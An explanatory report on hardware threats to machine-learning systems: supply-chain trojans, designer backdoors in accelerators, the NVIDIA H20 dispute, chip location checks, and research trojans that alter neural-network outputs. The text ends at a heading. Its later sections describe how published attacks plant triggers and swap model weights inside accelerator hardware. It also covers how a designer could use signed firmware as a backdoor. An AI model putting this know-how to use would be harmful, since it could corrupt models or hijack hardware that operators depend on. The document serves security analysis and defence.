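# Hardware threats to machine-learning systems: backdoors, trojans and faults, and how their likelihood compares with software attacks

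## Who can change the hardware under an AI model, and how a threat is written down

Hardware threats to machine-learning systems are the ways the chips that train or run a model can leak its contents, corrupt its results or stop working. A company that designs a chip could build in a hidden way to control it, or someone else in the supply chain could add a malicious circuit. Chips can also fail without an attacker, because they wear out, crash and occasionally miscalculate. Engineers first used the term "hardware trojan" for tampering by foreign factories, after chip companies began to outsource manufacturing, and now use it for malicious changes at any point in a chip's creation. Whoever runs an AI model has to weigh hardware threats against ordinary software attacks on the same machines, such as stealing a password or exploiting a known bug, because the same people and budget deal with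 both.

### The machine from the bottom up

NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, is a server for training and running AI models. It has eight accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. NVIDIA's accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), and Google calls its accelerators TPUs. Each accelerator in the DGX B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 2.3 terabytes. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that such memory comes in stacks inside the accelerator's package. While a model runs, this memory holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, and the accelerator often has to read them again for each piece of output. Owners can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but the accelerator must hold them in usable form when it multiplies by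 them.

Two Intel host processors run the operating system and hand work to the accelerators. An attacker with administrator rights on the host can potentially read the data that passes through it without attacking the accelerator, as Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*. Eight network cards connect directly to the GPUs and link the server to the rest of the cluster, and two more serve the storage and management networks.

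The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that lets operators control the machine remotely. It has its own network port and does not depend on the operating system. The DGX B300, for example, will not boot if fewer than three of its twelve power supplies work, and only its BMC remains available. Administrators can push firmware updates through a BMC even while the server is switched off, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

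Firmware is low-level code stored on the device that runs it. The management controller, GPUs, network cards and storage controllers all have firmware. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to its integrity among the most significant for an AI data centre, because firmware runs with high privileges beneath the operating system and survives reinstalling that system or replacing the disk. The operating system and the drivers, which are the programs that direct each device, sit above the firmware (for NVIDIA's GPUs, these include the CUDA software). The next layer is the machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which developers use to build and train models. The file of weights is at the top.

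An attacker who controls a low layer of the system usually controls the layers above it too, which is why hardware tampering is worrying in principle. But an attacker who only wants the model's weights can also attack near the top, where the weights are an ordinary file.

### The life of a chip

Several companies help make the hardware that an AI model runs on. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), NVIDIA says that TSMC and Samsung make its silicon wafers, that SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory, and that firms including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package its products. NVIDIA also licenses technology from third parties.

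Two studies trace what each kind of participant receives. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), written for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, follows a design from readable code to finished device. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, is similar but focuses more on people who conspire across stages. The table below combines both accounts and adds the shipping stage.

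| Stage | Who has access, and to what | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | Outside suppliers, to the ready-made circuit parts they sell | Their own block only |
| Chip design | The company's engineers and the makers of its design software, to the whole design as code | Anything, while it is still text |
| Layout | The company or an outside design house, to the code or the list of logic gates | Anything, including the added test circuits |
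| Fabrication | The foundry, to the finished map of transistors and wires | The map, or the chemical treatment of existing transistors |
| Packaging | An assembly firm, to finished silicon | The package, for example by adding an antenna |
| Testing and loading of keys | Test houses and provisioning staff, to working chips and secret keys | Which chips pass; who else gets the keys |
| Board and server assembly | Contract manufacturers, to packaged chips | Which chips and extra parts go on the board |
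| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses and inspectors, to boxed machines | Parts and firmware |
| Operation | Data-centre staff, repairers and remote administrators | Firmware, settings and replacement parts |

An attacker could use chip design software to alter a chip, because the program handles the complete design even though its maker never visits the chip company. This would be difficult to automate, since the tool would have to recognise a worthwhile target and insert the change by itself.

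Tampering gets harder as a chip moves from code to finished device, because a later attacker must first work out what the circuit does. Sisejkovic and colleagues score the effort as *E* = κ/τ, where κ rises from 1 for readable code to 3 for a layout and 5 for a finished device, and τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an outside one. They score impact as *I* = τ·δ, where δ is 2 for someone with direct access to the design and 1 for someone without. An employee of an outside design house who works on the code scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, while a foundry employee who alters the layout scores 1.5 and 4. Outside design houses and foundries therefore rank as the greatest danger.

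Rekhi and colleagues reach a different ranking. They give a conspiracy of designer, integrator (whoever joins the design blocks together) and manufacturer a severity of 10 for trojan insertion. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a very rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, where it is easier to spot. The two rankings differ mainly because Sisejkovic and colleagues assume that the company owning the design is honest, apart from the odd rogue employee, so their scores exclude a company that plants its own backdoor. Neither set of scores measures how often these attacks happen.

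The sources also differ on when the opportunity to tamper with hardware ends. Rekhi and colleagues say nobody can insert a trojan circuit into a chip after packaging, while the survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* includes attacks at the testing and distribution stages among its seven scenarios. Much of the difference depends on whether one considers only the silicon, which is fixed by then, or the whole product, which can still be altered before it reaches the customer. Bruce Schneier, in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, recalls that the US National Security Agency used the shipping process to subvert Cisco routers on their way to the Syrian telephone company. New rules can also add stops to a shipping route. Under a licence of February 2026, NVIDIA may send small numbers of its H200 chips to certain customers in China only after an inspection in the United States.

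### Three harms and three threats

Lee and colleagues use the standard division of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI operator, a loss of confidentiality means stolen weights or stolen data, such as a hospital's patient records. A loss of integrity means altered outputs or training, so the model answers wrongly or learns something it should not have. A loss of availability means lost computing time, from a slow service to a training run that stops. Unlike the other harms, theft requires the stolen material to leave the building and reach someone, so a circuit that can read the weights also needs a way to send them out.

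Three hardware threats can lead to these harms, and they differ in who acts, when, and with what purpose.

A **designer backdoor** is a hidden means of access or control that the company designing a chip deliberately adds during design, for its own ends or under pressure from a state. In Schneier's account of the dispute over the Chinese firm Huawei, the Chinese government could require the company to install backdoors in the network equipment it sells abroad.

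A **hardware trojan** is a malicious change to a circuit, made by anyone during design or manufacture, that stays idle until triggered. The condition that activates it is the trigger, and its effect is the payload. Some classifications also include circuits that are always on. A foundry, a supplier of design blocks or a single engineer may insert the trojan, normally without the knowledge of the company whose name is on the chip. If an engineer at that company acts against its wishes, the result is a trojan, not a designer backdoor. The two might look identical on the silicon, but the difference matters for detection. Comparing the finished chip with its design could expose something a foundry added, but not a designer's backdoor, because that is already in the design.

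A **fault** is a hardware malfunction. It can arise by accident, either from a manufacturing defect that tests miss or later from heat, radiation or age. Some faults crash the machine, while others cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no error. An attacker can also induce a fault in a healthy chip while it is in use, for instance with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

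Sisejkovic and colleagues include intention in their definition of a trojan because, they argue, an unintended change would be equivalent to a random fault. The definition is sensible but hard to apply in practice, since an operator who finds a wrong sum has to infer whether someone intended it.

### What counts as hardware

In this comparison of hardware and software threats, a defect or change in the physical circuit counts as hardware. Firmware counts as software because its maker can usually patch it, so a bug in a management controller's firmware is a software problem even though the controller is a chip. Rowhammer counts as hardware because the weakness is in the memory cells, even though a program triggers it. Boot code that a manufacturer fixes permanently into the silicon also counts as hardware because nobody can patch it.

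Some sources define hardware more broadly. Rekhi and colleagues list firmware among the places where an attacker might put a hardware trojan. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* puts 3,127 recorded vulnerabilities, 51.4% of those it counts in AI systems, under "GPU and AI hardware". That category covers NVIDIA's drivers, the CUDA libraries, the software that shares one GPU among several users, and the DGX machines. Most of these are code that an update can repair, so the 51.4% is not the share of vulnerabilities in the chips themselves.

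The patching test reflects what a defender can do. After a firmware attack, the owner can often install clean firmware, though it may take skill to be sure that nothing from the attack remains. A bad circuit stays until someone replaces the chip or finds a workaround.

### A threat as a chain of conditions

"A foundry could insert a trojan" is true and nearly useless for planning. To estimate a risk, one has to write down everything that must happen before the harm occurs, and then ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones have already happened:

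P(harm) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ given C₁) × P(C₃ given C₁ and C₂) × …

Expected loss = P(harm) × damage

Suppose a locksmith changes the lock on a flat, and the owner worries about a burglary with a secret copy of the key during the next year. The locksmith must have kept a copy (say 1 chance in 100), pick this flat (1 in 10), come when nobody is home (1 in 2) and get past the neighbours (1 in 2). The product is 1 in 4,000, so if a burglary would cost €8,000, the expected loss is €2. If the locksmith lives upstairs, he knows when the flat is empty and the neighbours are used to him, so the last two probabilities rise to nearly 1 and the expected loss to about €8. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that each probability has to be conditional, because one fact about the attacker can change several of them at once.

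*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) contains a threat precise enough to treat this way. Vendor A designs an accelerator honestly. Vendor B, a foundry or a supplier of design blocks, is malicious and alters the circuit before fabrication, so that the unit that multiplies and adds numbers wears out early and causes errors when a model runs. The change has to escape the tests that vendor A carries out before sale. Written as a chain:

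1. Vendor B is willing to sabotage these chips and has the skill to do it. (The think tank RAND grades attackers by capacity, from amateurs at OC1 to the top-priority operations of the strongest states at OC5.)
2. It makes the change without anyone in its own organisation stopping or exposing it.
3. The altered chips pass vendor A's tests.
4. They reach the operator in question.
5. The unit degrades during the chips' working life, and the errors do damage before anyone withdraws them.

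The paper assumes the first condition, which is acceptable in a threat model, and studies a technique that bears on the third and fifth. Much research on hardware attacks does the same. It can show that an attack would probably work if somebody tried it, but that is only one of the factors that are multiplied to get the likelihood of harm. Suppose that an attempted attack succeeds nine times in ten, and that the chance of an attempt is 1 in 10,000. The likelihood of harm is then 9 in 100,000, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the chance of an attempt, which cannot be measured in a laboratory.

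An attack that takes many steps is not necessarily unlikely. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on an aircraft in four steps. An employee of the chip's owner reveals what the chip is for; an outside design house adds a circuit that halts the processor on a radio signal; the assembly firm mounts an antenna in the package; and an employee of the aircraft builder installs that particular chip. If the four acted independently, the chance of all four steps happening would be tiny. If one state recruited them all, each later step would be much more likely once the first had happened. The researchers suggest that such cooperation may be more probable than one saboteur doing everything alone, but they leave its likelihood as an open question.

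Several chains may also end in the same harm. An attacker could obtain a model's weights through a trojan, a firmware bug or a stolen password, and if each probability is small, the chance that at least one route succeeds is roughly their sum. The estimates can be added only if they all cover the same period and the same set of machines. A probability per chip can be a poor guide to the risk for a whole data centre, because a manufacturing defect may affect a single chip, while a trojan in a foundry's masks, the stencils that print the circuit, would be in every chip made from them.

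## Judging whether a chip's designer has left a way in

The best-known accusation against a designer of AI accelerators concerns NVIDIA's H20, a chip the company made less powerful so that it could sell it in China under US export limits.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's internet, summoned NVIDIA over backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Fortune (2025) reported the regulator's concern that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

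In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It did not name the experts. It also gave no details of any circuit, firmware file or signal from an H20, so other laboratories had nothing to test.

Both grounds have some basis in the American debate. Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters earlier in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. This is evidence that NVIDIA could build such functions, but not that it had secretly done so.

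NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it also argued against proposals to add such controls. The denial is weak evidence, since a company with a secret backdoor would probably deny it too.

The dispute then became mixed up with trade policy. In August 2025, according to press reports at the time, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA asked suppliers to pause work on it. In December the US government agreed to let NVIDIA sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA has since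 halted H200 shipments to China. These events give little evidence about whether the H20 has a backdoor, because China also wants its companies to use Chinese chips and would have reason to discourage imports anyway.

### How a delay limits a distance

Chip tracking does not require a satellite receiver or a new circuit. It can rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip answered, and the server measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the answer. The chip's distance *d* from the server then satisfies

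d ≤ c × t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables take detours, and signing takes time. A strict check makes no allowance for these delays. Allowing for them would give a tighter estimate, but it would also let a smuggler with a faster connection than the server assumed make a chip seem closer than it is.

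A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the landmark but cannot make it arrive sooner than light would allow. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little, since the network may just be congested. The method also cannot distinguish between places that are close together, such as Hong Kong and neighbouring Shenzhen in mainland China, because each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. To fake a fast reply, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the landmark, or tamper with the landmark.

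NVIDIA has developed software that works similarly. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, it estimates which country a chip is in from the response time to NVIDIA's servers. It builds on the chips' confidential computing functions, which protect data while the chip works on it. In December 2025 NVIDIA presented the monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as optional software that customers install themselves. The program on the customer's machine is open source, and NVIDIA says the program can read data from the GPUs but cannot change their settings.

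On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced stricter export compliance that will require some companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional. The requirement applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They must be able to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

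### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The original text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on exported chips (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

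The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm the account. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says working prototypes already exist on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's own requirement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though it does not show how well they resist a determined smuggler.

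The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

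The requirements have become more flexible since 2025. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June would accept several kinds of evidence:

- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US company, or another body the government considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks through a landmark server, using software or firmware
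- any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds convincing.

If a check fails, the Secretary may require a report after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

Huizenga's version also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The Act is therefore poor evidence that the US government is ordering backdoors, but its wording does not forbid a designer to build a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, reads an earlier draft more strongly, as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. If a chip needs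 a valid licence to connect, whoever controls the licences can effectively shut it out.

### Why one side calls it a safeguard and the other a backdoor

American supporters of location checks see them as a way to enforce a condition of sale, since the checks would show whether the buyer has kept the chips where it agreed to. A Chinese buyer may see the same checks as a way for a rival government to locate its computers, through a company that must obey that government.

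Part of the disagreement is about whether the owner can refuse. NVIDIA distinguishes optional software that the user controls from a permanent kill switch, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. By that standard, Fleet Intelligence was plainly acceptable when customers could choose whether to install it, but its acceptability is less clear now that some foreign customers must install it.

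It also matters whether the connection carries only measurements or also commands. An answer to a location check reveals roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on, but it cannot stop the chip as a kill switch can. NVIDIA's warning that built-in controls would be a gift to hackers is a much stronger argument against kill switches than against location checks, since an attacker who stole the means of control might disable many chips at once. An attacker who broke into a location service would learn where data centres are, which could be valuable to a military but would not interrupt a training run.

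The remaining worry is that an update could make the software that answers location checks do other things too, so the buyer has to consider who can change it as well as what it does now.

### Four things that people call backdoors

People use "backdoor" for at least four things: a secret way in left by the designer, a documented remote-control feature, an undocumented debugging function and an accidental flaw. Three questions help to tell them apart.

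1. **Did the designer add the function on purpose?** If not, it is an accidental flaw.
2. **Do the documents available to buyers explain what it does and who can use it?** If so, it is a documented feature, even if buyers dislike it.
3. **Is it there to test and repair the chip, or to give someone access without the owner's agreement?** An undisclosed function for testing is a debugging function. An undisclosed function for access is a designer backdoor.

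The third question, about intent, is the hardest because the same circuit can serve both engineers and intruders. A function is more suspicious if it works over a network, needs a secret that only an outsider holds, or stays active in chips on sale when engineers needed it only in the factory. Evidence that someone disguised it would also raise suspicion. But a competent designer might avoid all these signs, so internal documents or witnesses would often be the only good evidence of intent.

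| Case | On purpose? | Disclosed? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes | Yes | Documented remote-access feature |
| Crypto AG machines | Yes | No | Designer backdoor |
| VIA C3 processors | Yes | Only in outline | Mostly undocumented debugging function |
| Spectre and Meltdown | No | No | Accidental flaws |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Documented monitoring feature |
| H20, as alleged | Not established | NVIDIA denies that it exists | Unproven designer backdoor |

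The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, encrypted phone calls but let police with legal authority listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. With each call, the chip sent that call's key in a data field that the government could unlock by combining the two halves. The government disclosed this access, although it classified the cipher, so Clipper was not a secret backdoor.

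NVIDIA uses Clipper as its main historical warning and mentions that researchers found fundamental flaws in it. The best-known flaw let users encrypt calls without giving the police a usable key, but it did not help outsiders listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could forge the data field because the chip checked it with a code of only 16 bits. There are 65,536 such codes, and finding a match by trial and error took about 42 minutes on average. NVIDIA also objects that a central store of keys is a tempting target. That objection does not depend on this flaw and is more relevant to a GPU kill switch.

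Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, is a clear case of a designer backdoor. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies weakened its machines so they could read customers' messages. Customers could examine the machines, yet many used them for decades.

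Some VIA C3 processors, sold in the early 2000s, accept a second set of instructions that lets a program bypass the barrier between ordinary software and the operating system. The security researcher Christopher Domas demonstrated this in 2018 and called it a backdoor. A program normally needed high privileges to enable the instructions, but Domas found that some machines had them enabled from the start. VIA disclosed in its manual that there was an alternative instruction set for testing and debugging, but left out the details. The evidence therefore fits a badly secured debugging function better than a backdoor left by the designer.

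A hardware function that a designer included for an innocent reason can do as much harm as a deliberate backdoor. In 2023 researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had broken into iPhones partly by using hardware controls that Apple had not publicly documented. The researchers suspected that the controls were for testing or that Apple had included them by mistake.

Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in 2018, are flaws in how processors guess what a program will do next. The guesses make programs faster but can leave traces of secret data. NVIDIA cites the quick response to them as the right way to handle a vulnerability. The flaws also show that a serious but unintended weakness can remain in widely sold chips for years.

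The regulator's statement about the H20 doesn't answer the first question, because it doesn't identify a function to examine. The chip may still have a backdoor, but the public case for one rests mostly on what NVIDIA could build and what some US politicians want it to build.

### How likely a designer backdoor is

For a backdoor to harm a particular buyer, the chip's designer must have a motive, build the backdoor without an employee exposing it, get it past outside tests, and use it against that buyer without the buyer stopping it.

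A chip's designer is unusually able to leave a way in. It chooses the circuit, writes the specification and decides what to document, and its product reaches the customer through an ordinary sale.

The motive is much more doubtful. A company that sells accelerators has little commercial reason to sabotage its customers, so most of the risk comes from a state that can compel or persuade it. The chance that this state would act varies greatly between buyers. As an invented example, suppose there is 1 chance in 200 that a product has a working backdoor that stays secret. If the chance that the state would successfully use it against an ordinary company in an allied country is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood of harm is 5 in a million. If the chance for a laboratory working for a rival military is 1 in 5, the likelihood is 1 in 1,000, which makes the same chip 200 times as risky for the laboratory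 as for the company.

The chance that a backdoor exists can also depend on where the chip is sold. A backdoor in a chip sold everywhere would endanger the designer's home market as well, and many more people might find it. NVIDIA made the H20 for China, so it could in principle have changed that chip without affecting American customers. This is a reason to judge the H20 separately, but not evidence that NVIDIA did so.

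The main argument against a designer leaving a backdoor is how much it could lose if the backdoor were exposed. Foreign customers would have reason to stop buying, and governments might ban its products. Lau and colleagues report that NVIDIA lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, which gives a very rough idea of how much such a company has to lose. The scandal involved personal relationships and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, not a backdoor, and the fall also reflects the loss of a leader, though he returned after 11 days.

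Exposure is not always such a strong deterrent. Crypto AG kept selling machines after newspapers raised suspicions about it in the 1990s. A designer might also hope to pass off a backdoor as an ordinary mistake. The threat of losing Chinese customers also matters less to NVIDIA than it did in 2025. Eastland reports that the company has told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

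A secret backdoor in the silicon seems unlikely for most buyers who are not in conflict with the designer's government. A rival state's military or intelligence agency cannot assume this, because the designer's government would have a strong motive to plant one and might accept the consequences of being caught.

### Control without changing the silicon

A designer who wanted access could usually get it more easily through malicious firmware than through a hidden circuit. NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, check the digital signature on NVIDIA's firmware before running it. This protects the owner from a stranger's firmware, but NVIDIA holds the signing key and could sign firmware that contains a backdoor.

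If a government ordered a designer to disable one customer's accelerators, the designer could write firmware that stops the chips on a certain date, sign it, and include it in an update that also fixes a real security bug. The customer would have a good reason to install the update, and the chips would run the new firmware because its signature is valid. The designer could also use the driver, since part of it runs inside the host's operating system.

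A designer with a motive to install a backdoor would probably choose firmware or drivers before altering the circuit, which makes a silicon backdoor less likely than the motive alone would suggest. With firmware or drivers, the designer does not have to decide years in advance what it will need, and it can send the malicious version to one customer instead of putting a backdoor in every chip. It can also remove the evidence from machines that install a later update, whereas a malicious circuit stays in the chip, where anyone who learns how to look could find it.

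A backdoor in the chip would still be useful in some cases. It could keep working on a machine whose owner refuses updates, and it would survive a clean installation of all the software. A state that expected its target to isolate the machines might think this worth the extra trouble.

Outsiders could also steal the signing key. In 2022 hackers who had broken into NVIDIA leaked two of its code-signing certificates, and criminals then used them to make malicious Windows programs look like NVIDIA's. Those certificates were for signing Windows software, not GPU firmware, but a stolen firmware key would give an attacker much of the designer's power. Since firmware and drivers count as software here, a buyer who worries about the designer should start by controlling updates.

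### What a buyer can check

A buyer can put the accelerators behind a firewall that permits only known connections, which makes it harder to send a remote shutdown command or to smuggle out stolen weights. The buyer can also record the traffic and look for unexplained connections. These measures do not protect against a chip that stops on a fixed date or fails when it cannot renew a licence, and they do not rule out a trigger hidden in the data that the model processes.

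A buyer can also control which software it installs. It can delay updates and test them on a few machines first, although this leaves known bugs unfixed for longer. It can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program and of part of NVIDIA's Linux driver. But the GPU's firmware comes as a compiled file, which is much harder to understand.

Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation, in which a device signs a report of the firmware and settings it is running. According to NVIDIA, the program collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates based on NVIDIA's "root of trust", the key that gives the others their authority. NVIDIA's online service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA produced when it built the firmware. The customer receives a pass or fail result daily or on demand.

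Passing attestation is good evidence that nobody other than NVIDIA has replaced the firmware. It does not show whether NVIDIA itself left a way in, because NVIDIA made the chip, the keys, the reference values and the service that checks the chip against those values. The service also does not provide attestation for Hopper chips, which include the H20.

Customers could get more from attestation by comparing their measurements with each other. If a designer sent malicious firmware to only one company, that company's measurements should differ from those of other companies with the same chip model and firmware version. To avoid a mismatch, the designer would have to send the malicious firmware to everyone, which increases the chance that someone finds it. This comparison would not work if the chip itself reported false measurements.

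Even a government with privileged access may not get a clear answer. A British centre examined Huawei's source code, but its oversight board reported in 2019 that it could offer only limited assurance. The centre had found serious defects, which British officials attributed to poor engineering and not to interference by the Chinese state. The centre also could not fully confirm that the code it had read was the code running in the equipment. A buyer of accelerators normally has even less to examine, since it does not receive the chip's design.

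Ordinary testing cannot prove that a secret function is absent. If the function is triggered by one particular 64-bit number, a tester would have about 18 billion billion possibilities to try, which would take up to 585 years at a billion per second. Physical inspection can reveal some changes to a circuit, but a backdoor in the original design would match the plans. The buyer would have to understand what every part of the chip is for, and then still decide whether an unexplained function was a backdoor or a tool that an engineer forgot to document.

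## Judging whether a hidden circuit could alter a model's output

Unlike a designer backdoor, a hardware trojan does not need the cooperation of the company that designs the chip. Researchers have designed several trojans that make a neural network give wrong answers when triggered. The best-documented ones attack small image classifiers, so it is much less clear what a trojan could do to a large language model in a data centre.

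### How a circuit changes an answer

A neural network that classifies images works in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. The last layer gives each possible label a score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose a traffic-sign network gives a picture 9 points for "stop" and 4 for "right of way". A hidden circuit that adds 10 to the second score changes the output to "right of way", even though the picture and the weights file are intact. The circuit could also change a weight or an activation earlier in the calculation.

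The trigger determines when the hidden circuit alters the model's output. It could be a coloured sticker on a sign, one exact image, or the thousandth picture since the machine started. The trigger circuit compares a few values inside the chip with stored ones and switches on the payload if they match. The attacker wants a condition so rare that ordinary testing never produces it.

Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker wants. They also report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the network labels correctly, because a drop would make the owner suspicious. The extra circuitry matters because it could also make the owner suspicious.

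### The chip comes before the model

The attacker's main difficulty is that a chip is usually older than the models it runs. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* that companies design accelerators such as Google's TPU without knowing which models customers will run, and that a model often does not exist yet when the factory makes the chip. A trojan that changed a fixed set of weights in an unknown model would probably do nothing useful for the attacker.

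An accelerator receives a model in pieces, as streams of numbers that contain nothing to identify the model or the purpose of a given weight. The attacks below differ mainly in how they work around this lack of information.

### A network wired into the chip

Clements and Lao were among the first to propose such trojans, in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). They avoided the difficulty by assuming that the designer had built a trained network permanently into the chip, so an attacker in the supply chain would receive the weights along with the circuit, but not the training or test data.

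The researchers chose one image as the trigger and calculated which neurons a trojan would have to disturb to make the network mislabel it. In the fifth layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, the trojan had to disturb about two of the 5,880 neurons to cause any mislabeling, and about 23 to force a particular label. Across all the layers and settings they tried, the attack succeeded for 95% to 100% of trigger images and changed no answers on the test data.

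Clements and Lao ran these experiments entirely in software. They sketched possible circuits but built none, so the number of neurons is only a rough guide to how large the trojan would be. They discussed defences without testing any. Each trojan responds to one particular image, so its trigger is less useful to an attacker than a sticker that works on every stop sign.

### Programming the trojan after delivery

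Warnecke and colleagues (released in 2023, presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2024) describe a hardware trojan that works even if the attacker doesn't know the model in advance. The trojan is empty when the chip leaves the factory. Once the chip is in use, for example in a car, the attacker extracts the model, works out which weights to change and loads the replacements into the trojan, which could be done through a remote update or during a visit to a workshop. The trojan then swaps in the replacements whenever the accelerator loads that model. The copy in the car's memory stays the same, so checking that file doesn't reveal the change.

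The attacker therefore needs access twice, first to the chip's design or manufacture and later to the finished product. The attacker doesn't need the training data. The researchers instead used 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city.

The researchers put the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange by loading a new configuration. They targeted VGG-16, an image network they had trained on German traffic signs. The trojan was meant to make the network read a stop sign as "right of way" when a patch covered 6.25% of the picture.

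In software, changing seven weights gave a success rate of 90%. The FPGA accelerator stores weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time, and this rounding, known as quantization, weakened the backdoor. On the FPGA, replacing 30 weights gave a success rate of 78.15%, and the rate levelled off at 83% from about 40 weights. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model after quantization. The trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and did not slow it down.

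The researchers say the 30 weights are 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage fits only the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. VGG-16 has more than ten million weights in total, so the true share is far smaller.

Using an FPGA made it much easier to load the replacement weights. The researchers did this by reconfiguring the FPGA, and did not build the separate programming channel that a custom chip would need. Without such a channel, the attacker would have to guess the model in advance. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack would transfer easily to custom chips such as the TPU, which has a similar architecture, but they have not shown this.

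They also tested no defences. They argue that tools for examining models must fail, which is convincing for a scan of the weights file, since that file is clean, but less so for a test of the whole machine. An operator could run the same inputs through the accelerator and a software copy of the quantized model and compare the answers, which would expose the trojan if some of the inputs contained the trigger. Shuffling the weights before sending them to the accelerator would also prevent the trojan from locating the ones it should replace.

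### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

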